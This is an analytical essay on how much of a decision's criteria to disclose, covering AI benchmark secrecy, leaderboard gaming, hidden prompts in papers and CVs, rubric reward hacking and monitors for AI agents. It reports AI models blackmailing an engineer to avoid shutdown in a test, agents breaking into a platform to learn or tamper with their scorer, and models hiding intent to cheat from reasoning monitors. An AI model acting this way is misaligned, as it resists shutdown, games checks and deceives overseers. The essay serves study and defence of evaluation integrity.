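Measuring errors can be expensive. The retailer had to hold 200 extra interviews, but a lender would have to make real loans to people it had meant to refuse. Suppose it lends to 200 of them, earning $1,500 from each of the 120 who repay and losing $6,000 on each of the 80 who default. The experiment then costs $300,000. The lender could instead estimate the errors from approved borrowers with similar records, but this assumes that the people it refused would have behaved like the people it approved, which is what the experiment would test.

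The results may also be imprecise. With only 100 rejected women interviewed, the true number of suitable women among all 700 could plausibly be from about 150 to 270. That range is precise enough to show a serious gap here, but a shop with 40 applicants a year could learn almost nothing this way.

A decision-maker that measures its own errors can also influence the result. If the interviewers share the software's preference for unbroken careers, they will call many of the rejected women unsuitable, and the gap will seem to shrink. It would also seem to shrink if the retailer defined a suitable manager as someone who has never taken a career break. An auditor would therefore need to examine how the retailer defines success as well as its figures.

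Unequal errors don't always mean that a rule is bad. If a smaller share of one group is suitable, even a score that means the same thing for everyone will often reject more of that group's suitable members, proportionally. This can't explain the retailer's figures, because the women were suitable slightly more often than the men. But it will be a legitimate explanation for other decision-makers, and regulators will have to spend time on cases where nothing is wrong.

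Staged disclosure is also slow. A woman the software rejected in March may need another job by May, while the retailer and the regulator could still be arguing about career breaks a year later. The process might help future applicants, but she needs the reasons for her own rejection straight away.

Regulators also need enough staff to judge these explanations. The Colorado General Assembly's Senate text sets aside $46,190 for the state's law department in the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that it will need the equivalent of 0.4 full-time employees. That little staff time wouldn't be enough to investigate many scoring systems from scratch. Putting the burden of proof on companies would therefore matter a great deal, because a company that couldn't explain its error rates would have to disclose more even if the department hadn't proved that the software was biased.

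## When should the tests used on AI systems be made public?

When an AI model is tested, the decision-maker is whoever runs the test, and the decision subjects are the model and its developer. Customers use the results to choose between models, and developers use them to judge whether a model is safe to release. A developer that learns the questions in advance can train its model on all of them and on thousands of variations, which is much more preparation than a job applicant could do with advance knowledge of interview questions.

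### Four things a tester can release

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 requests for help with fraud and counts how often a model complies. The tester can release any of the following, and at different times:

- The quality it is testing, which is whether the model refuses to help with fraud. A developer that learns this early can train its model to refuse fraud of every kind, which is improvement.
- The scoring method. Suppose the scoring software treats any answer that opens with a refusal as safe. A developer that knew this could train its model to refuse in the first line and then help anyway. But outsiders could also point out the flaw, and the tester could fix it before any results counted.
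- A few sample items. These show how long the requests are and whether the model can use tools such as email, so that a good model doesn't fail because its software can't handle the format.
- The actual items. A model that has learned to refuse one request for a fake text message from a bank may still write one from a delivery company, so its score would rise more than its safety.

In a *held-out test*, the tester keeps the items from everyone who builds or trains the model. Pupils who see the words in a spelling test beforehand still learn to spell them, but a model that learns to refuse only the 1,000 requests in a test is of little use.

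### How published items reach the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, so a test can end up in the training data without anyone intending it:

1. The tester posts the questions and answers on a site for sharing code or data.
2. Researchers quote some of them in papers, and other people translate them or post solutions.
3. Software that collects web pages copies all of this into the next model's training text.
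4. The developer searches the text for known test items and deletes the matches. If it looks only for long runs of identical words, it misses translations and rewordings.

Some testers put a long random code in their files and ask developers to leave any page that contains it out of their training data. This doesn't help once someone has quoted a question without the code.

Developers can also write their own training examples that resemble a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with a test that puts a model in a fictional dilemma. In one version, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of experiments on models whose initial training on large amounts of text came before Anthropic published the test, so that text couldn't have included descriptions of it.

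The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI resisted the temptation. They measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| What the model trained on | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
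| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the researchers also ran automated audits, which check for bad behaviour in many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the dilemmas before releasing it, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training like this can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

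Hiding the exact items wouldn't have prevented the problem, because the researchers needed only the form of the test to write their own cases. A tester who wants to catch this kind of training needs hidden tests that differ in form, as the audits did. The good result from the advice examples is a reason to publish the quality being tested, since a developer has to know what good behaviour is before teaching it. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

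### How scores give away a hidden test

A test's answers can leak even if nobody sees its questions. Suppose it has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the tester reports exact scores to anyone who submits a set of answers. A developer submits one set, changes its answer to the first question and submits again. If the score rises from 50.0% to 50.1%, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 49.9%, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can learn every answer in about 1,000 submissions.

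The tester can make this harder by rounding scores to whole percentages, but another method still works. The developer submits many sets of random answers and reverses every answer in any set that scores below 50%, which lifts it above 50%. The sets are then right on about 51.3% of questions on average, and the developer answers each question by majority vote among them.

| Random sets submitted | Score of the majority vote |
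|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 400 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 79% |

This system knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

Few developers would do this on purpose, but choosing the version of a model that scores best on a test has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions that would each get 70% right in the long run. On 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 1.4 points, so the best of the 50 will score about 73%. If the developer picks that version and publishes its score, the score will overstate the model's ability by about 3 points, even though the developer hasn't cheated.

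In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists proposed a remedy called the *reusable holdout*. The developer scores its model on its own practice data and asks the tester whether the score holds on the hidden data. If the practice score is 80% and the hidden score is 79%, the tester just confirms the 80%, which reveals very little about the hidden items. If the practice score is 88% instead, the tester gives the hidden score with a small random error added. The tester can make only a limited number of these corrections before it needs new items.

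Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, offer a simpler method for public leaderboards. The board shows a team's best score so far and changes only if a new submission beats it by more than a fixed margin. It then shows the new score, rounded. With a margin of one point, a team might see this:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | What the leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
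| 2 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 72% |

A developer that changes one answer at a time now learns nothing, because each change moves the score by only 0.1 points. One that submits 400 random sets will see the board change a handful of times at most. Blum and Hardt prove that the board stays accurate even when teams base each submission on earlier results. It also worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. However, a team with a real improvement of half a point gets no credit.

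A team can get round the limit by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with ten accounts would require the organiser to write about ten times as many. Halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many items.

### How working tests divide their items

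According to *AILuminate* (2025), the safety test run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, has two matching sets of 12,000 prompts. Developers practise on one set, and MLCommons grades models on the other, which it keeps confidential. It publishes a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request. It can also rotate reserve prompts into the confidential set. If a model gave dangerous answers to 1% of the old confidential prompts but 4% of new ones of the same kind, its developer would probably have fitted it to the old ones.

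This design protects the official items well, but the practice and official sets are "conceptually identical". Anthropic's results suggest that a developer could train on the practice prompts, do well on the official ones and still have a model that misbehaves in other settings.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, gives models puzzles that require them to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, it made three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so a developer could in principle keep a copy of the puzzles. The private set is for a competition in which entrants submit software that runs without an internet connection.

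A tester with both public and hidden items can compare the scores on each. A higher score on the public items can be a sign that they have influenced training. In December 2024, on an earlier version of the puzzles, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 82.8% on the public set and 75.7% on the semi-private one. The semi-private set had only 100 puzzles, so luck could explain the 7-point gap, as could a difference in difficulty.

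Other testers use items that are newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench, a programming test from 2024, takes problems from coding contests and records their dates. It found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on one site's problems published from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that earlier problems had been in their training data. New items don't stay new for long, though, and a model that can search the web during the test may find a solution posted the day before.

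LiveBench, a test that covers several subjects, delays the release of its newest questions but makes older ones public, so outsiders can check those for mistakes. If it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden questions at the start, outsiders could also check, once the questions were released, that nobody had swapped any.

| Design | What a developer can see before the test | Main weakness |
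|---|---|---|
| Public practice items and hidden official ones | Many items of the same kind | It can train for the format |
| Semi-private items | Nothing, until it runs its model on them | It could keep a copy |
| Items newer than the training data | Older items | New items soon become old, and models may look up answers |
| Delayed release | Items from past tests | The next test may resemble them |

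### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena seemed to avoid the problem of leaked questions because it has no fixed set of them. Visitors type in their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found another way to inflate a score. The Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also tested several versions of their own models privately, and found they could gain an advantage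 even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

The Arena's operators replied that their policy on unreleased models had been public since 2024, and that a company that submits more versions than others isn't getting special treatment. They also objected to the simulation, arguing that choosing the best of ten versions isn't a statistical error if the versions really differ in quality, and that if one was merely lucky, new votes after its release will correct its score.

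The reply is right about luck, provided the final score rests mostly on new votes. It is less convincing about real differences between versions, because the version Arena visitors like best may just write longer or friendlier answers. In April 2025, the leaderboard included a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower when the Arena added it. A leaderboard could deal with much of this, without helping anyone game the votes, by publishing how many versions each company had tried and all their scores.

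### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

Testers who hide their scoring method have to consider what a capable model might do to discover it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

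Secret scoring therefore didn't keep these agents working on the task they were given. But publishing all the details might have made things worse, because agents trying to trick the scorer could have used them to do it. The tester could tell agents exactly what counts as a valid solution, which they need to do the task properly, but keep its methods for detecting cheating secret. The tester also has to run the scorer where the agents can't access it.

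### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

When testers keep their questions secret, other people can't find the faulty ones and may keep relying on scores from them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has been public since 2020. Researchers who rechecked a sample of it in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

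Outsiders can use errors in a test's answer key to detect gaming. If the key is wrong for 6 questions in 100, a model that knows every correct answer will score 94%, so one that scores 99% has probably learned the key. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell that 99% is suspicious.

The public also can't check who has seen a hidden test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that it mostly kept unpublished. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Rival developers didn't have that access, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Anyone who compared OpenAI's scores with a rival's needed to know about the access, even though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

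### Reviewers with private access

An outside reviewer can check a hidden test without publishing it. If she reads 100 items chosen at random and finds 6 with a wrong answer in the answer key, the share of such items in the whole test is probably between about 2% and 13%. She can report that range, and who has had access to the items, without helping any developer.

METR has done similar work with the evidence behind developers' safety claims. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and left some material out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to review one section for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities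 were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers had only the report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a veto creates the same problem as private trials on a leaderboard, because people can't know whether the company would have allowed a worse result to be published.

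Reviews like this can also make a company correct its claims. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In March, METR's (2026) main doubt about Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model might recognise when it was being tested. Keeping test items secret can't solve this problem, because questions that nobody has seen before can still look like test questions.

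Anthropic has since given METR more access. Six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), describes the 15 October announcement of this arrangement.

A developer can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*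 (2025) judged that the redactions in Anthropic's report were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

A reviewer's judgment matters most when it differs from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can see that the two organisations disagreed, but they would need the unpublished data to judge which was right.

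## What should AI judges and monitors tell those they assess?

AI systems review scientific papers, sort job applications, score the answers of other models in training, and monitor *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as paying invoices or writing software. A job applicant may rewrite her CV a few times to suit the software that reads it, whereas a model in training can produce thousands of answers and learn from the score of each one.

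### Papers and CVs written for an AI reader

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that some research papers contained instructions that AI software could read but human readers couldn't see. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers on a public site for new research. Ten just demanded a positive review. Three gave the AI reviewer a full outline that praised the paper and played down its faults. One author said the text was there to test whether reviewers were misusing AI, but Lin points out that such a test wouldn't need to ask for praise. There were probably more cases, because authors could remove the text before posting a paper.

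The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had forbidden its reviewers to use AI that year, but it still called such instructions misconduct. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), it compared planting them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The next year, ICML told reviewers that it banned authors from planting instructions and would enforce the ban with detection software.

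Job applicants do the same. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the hiring company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of these texts only added content, such as a list of skills, and gave no instructions. The share of CVs with hidden text fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number kept growing because people sent more applications. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) describes a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, which may refer to the number rather than the share.

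A much higher share, 41% of American job seekers, admitted using hidden text in a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse (Fortune, 2025). Yet Greenhouse found tricks in only about 1% of the CVs it reviewed in early 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Part of the gap could arise because someone who used hidden text once would count in the survey even if she had also sent fifty ordinary CVs.

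Employers have updated their software, and hireEZ now uses the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built. Some recruiters reject anyone they catch using hidden text. The Star also describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after she added hidden instructions. We can't tell from her experience whether the instructions made the difference, and Zhang and colleagues chose for ethical reasons not to test whether hidden text worked. One applicant who used hidden text argued that if recruiters could screen CVs with AI, he could do this. An employer that rejects people for hidden text could avoid the argument by saying so in the job advertisement, which wouldn't help anyone game the decision.

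Visible edits are harder to forbid. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 papers submitted to another machine-learning conference, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers, but the study could not determine whether human reviewers would also have been more likely to accept the edited papers. Some of these edits may have improved the papers by making them clearer, but they didn't improve the science.

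Secrecy gives little protection against authors who reword their papers to raise their scores. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewording an abstract can raise scores even if the authors don't know which model will read it or what instructions the model has. A more direct remedy, proposed in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), is for conferences to check, before relying on AI reviewers, that their scores don't systematically rise when authors change only the presentation.

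A conference can also give authors less to gain from writing for an AI reviewer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviews were clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation, and didn't replace any human reviewers. About 54% of survey respondents found them useful, but only 14% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Some respondents still feared that authors would start writing for the AI. The organisers published details of the system's instructions after the conference, so if they reuse those instructions, later authors will be able to read the details in advance.

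### When people know only that an AI will judge them

Several laws on automated decisions require organisations to say that they use AI, and some require little else beforehand. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested the effect of such a notice on its own. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people who believed an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human. They assumed an AI would value these traits.

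In one study, researchers imagined an employer that accepted only people who rated themselves above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking. Under this rule, 27% of participants would have got the job when assessed by AI but not when assessed by a human. Some might have passed the cutoff anyway, since few people answer the same questions identically twice. But participants' answers also moved further from how they described themselves when nobody was assessing them.

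The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider that their assumption about the AI might be wrong, and it reversed when they asked people for reasons why an AI might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, advises employers to disclose both that they use AI and what it evaluates. This seems sensible, because applicants would no longer have to guess the criteria. However, the studies it reports only changed people's beliefs about AI in general. They didn't test whether applicants describe themselves more honestly when they know the real criteria, and some might just exaggerate different qualities.

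### Training a model against a rubric

Developers often train a model on questions that have no single right answer. To score its answers, they write a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do, and have another AI model act as the judge. Suppose someone asks what to do about a swollen ankle. The rubric gives 2 points for mentioning rest and ice, 3 for listing signs that the person needs a doctor, 3 for explaining how to take a painkiller safely, and 2 for clear language. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about the painkiller gets 7 out of 10. Training then makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

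The model could game this rubric by listing 20 warning signs, half of them wrong, and still get the 3 points, because no item deducts points for false statements.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on medical and science questions this way. The models never saw the rubrics, only the questions, but they could learn from their scores what earned points, much as a developer can learn the answers to a hidden test.

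The researchers then had three stronger AI judges check the items that, according to the judge used in training, a model had just begun to satisfy. When the training judge was weak, the share of these items that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, the share was between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

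A better judge couldn't correct a bad rubric, however. After training with the better judge on medical questions, the three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of questions when they used the rubric. When they compared answers without it, they preferred the original model's answers for 78%. They also rated each quality on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality of the answers | Change after training |
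|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and fewer than 9% depended on avoiding mistakes or other faults. This may explain why the answers became longer and made more false claims, though the researchers didn't test this by changing the rubrics. All the judges were AI models too, so they may share some mistakes.

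A developer can make the rubric less predictable by changing which items count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out some items at each training step. They also had a stronger judge score the model's answers to separate test questions, and never used those scores for training. With a fixed rubric, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training for the largest model.

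| Items left out at each step | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

A trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a summary, now earns points only on the steps when that item counts. This resembles the proposal to make the weights of hospital targets unpredictable so that managers couldn't neglect anything. The method worked better when the researchers left out similar items together, because otherwise a similar item that remained could still reward the same trick.

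Randomly omitting rubric items slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points when about half the items were missing. Leaving out 60% of the medical items did slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining items covered too little of what makes a good answer. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

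Leaving items out also doesn't add one that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false warning signs. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing flaws in a rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study when a model in training starts to exploit them.

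Hiding a rubric's text from a model therefore does little if the model receives scores based on that rubric. It seems more useful to have a second judge whose scores never enter training, as Yang and colleagues did, and to stop training when that judge's scores start to fall. Like a held-out test, the second judge becomes less useful if the developer keeps choosing the version of the model that it scores highest.

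### What a monitor should tell an agent

An agent that pays a company's invoices may take hundreds of actions a day. A *monitor*, often another AI model, checks these actions and can block them or alert a person. In Dan-Cohen's terms, "Never send customer data outside the company" is a conduct rule, and the agent must know it to follow it. The patterns that make the monitor raise an alarm belong to a decision rule, and the agent can do its job without knowing them.

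AI companies already publish conduct rules for their models. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, and to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should object openly or decline rather than quietly sabotage the work. Microsoft's September 2026 draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal, it requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

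Publishing rules like these carries little risk of gaming, because a model that accepts every shutdown to satisfy the rule is doing what Microsoft wants. Publishing them also lets users object to rules they think are wrong. But a published rule doesn't show that a model follows it, so a company still needs a monitor.

Suppose the invoice agent tries to email a list of payments to the company's outside accountant, and the monitor blocks the message. The monitor should immediately tell the agent which rule the email seemed to break and how to ask a person for approval. If the agent learned only that the email had failed, it might assume a technical fault and look for another way to send the list.

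Appeals matter because even an accurate monitor blocks many harmless actions. Suppose 10 actions in 100,000 are forbidden. A monitor that catches 9 of them but also blocks 1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless actions, so fewer than one block in 100 will be justified. An agent could find the monitor's threshold by trying repeatedly, as the loan officers did when they re-entered applicants' details. After a few blocks, the case should therefore go to a person.

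Conferences have tried similar arrangements with their human reviewers. For ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed in advance not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked by hiding an instruction in each paper that would leave a recognisable mark in a review written by AI. They found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had broken it. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one.

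These reviewers had fair notice because they knew the rule, whether or not they knew about the check. The checking method was public for almost the whole review period. The organisers thought it might catch only the most careless reviewers, and nobody knows how many more it would have caught if it had stayed secret.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions in 2026 and declined to discuss them in detail, saying that this would make them less effective. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, noticed a hidden instruction, thought the paper's authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper. NeurIPS has told reviewers who asked about the hidden text not to penalise papers for it, but others may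 have rejected papers without asking. Telling all reviewers that the organisers might add hidden text would have prevented some of these mistakes, but it would also have warned those who were breaking the rule.

Capable AI agents are likely to be more careful than reviewers who paste in a chatbot's answer, so there is a stronger case for keeping detection details from them. But if a developer trains an agent to avoid alarms, the agent can learn what triggers them even if the developer never publishes the details, the same way models learn a hidden rubric.

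| Information | The agent and the people using it | The overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Before the agent starts work | Before the agent starts work |
| That the monitor may check any action | Before the agent starts work | Before the agent starts work |
| The rule behind a block, and how to appeal | As soon as the monitor blocks something | At any time, with the full record |
| How often the monitor blocks harmless actions | In regular published figures | The figures and the cases behind them |
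| What triggers an alarm | Not disclosed | In full |

The overseer could be a safety team that didn't build the monitor, an outside auditor or a regulator. If nobody outside the team that runs the monitor can see what triggers it, a badly designed monitor could go on blocking honest work, or missing serious violations, without anyone finding out. A method presented at the Peer Review Congress also kept its criteria secret from the people being assessed but not from their overseers, since editors knew which marks would reveal an AI-written review and reviewers didn't.

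### Who should read an AI judge's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Juries deliberate in secret partly to protect candour, shield jurors from pressure and let them change their minds. Some of these reasons apply to an AI judge more than others.

Central bankers spoke less freely when they expected outsiders to read their words, because they had reputations to protect. An AI judge has no career, but training can have a similar effect on what it writes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and other researchers at OpenAI studied a model that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat,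 it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. The study was of an agent, not a judge, but a company could teach a judge to hide its reasons in the same way, by training it to write reasoning that rejected applicants complain about less. The threat to candour therefore comes mainly from training on the reasoning, and a company can avoid that while still letting people read it.

An AI judge may give way to pressure from the person it is assessing. *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) found that language models changed their answers 46% of the time on average when challenged, and became less accurate. Newer models may be firmer, but an applicant who could read a judge's reasoning while it was still deciding would know which point to challenge. This supports withholding the reasoning from her until the judge has decided. Before then, she should still be able to correct a wrong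 date on her CV, which she can do without seeing the reasoning.

The argument that judges need privacy to change their minds is the weakest. AAAI's system drafted each review, criticised the draft and then revised it, and it had no pride to protect. A draft can still mislead an author, for instance by criticising an experiment that the final review accepts. That is a reason to give authors only the finished review, but not to hide the drafts from an auditor.

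An AI judge's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, as a human jury's may. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later models may differ, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a judge's reasoning explains its decision.

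An employer can test the reasons an AI judge gives for its decision. Suppose the judge rejects an applicant and cites her lack of budgeting experience. The employer adds this experience to a copy of her CV, and the judge still rejects her. The employer then removes an eight-month career break from another copy, and the judge accepts her. The employer should repeat each test several times, because the judge's answers may vary by chance. If the results hold, the career break mattered more than the budgeting experience, and a letter based on the judge's written reasoning could have led her to take a budgeting course that wouldn't have helped.

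Even unreliable reasoning can help an overseer find faults. Mahmoud and colleagues used their AI judges' explanations to sort 53,447 wrongly credited rubric items by type. In about a third, the training judge had accepted an answer that did only part of what the item required. AAAI also saved a record of every stage of its reviews for auditors. When Biswas and colleagues tested the system on papers with planted errors, the stage that assessed a paper's significance found 82 of 154 errors of that kind, but the final reviews mentioned only 69. Someone who saw only the final reviews couldn't tell whether the system had missed an error or found it and left it out.
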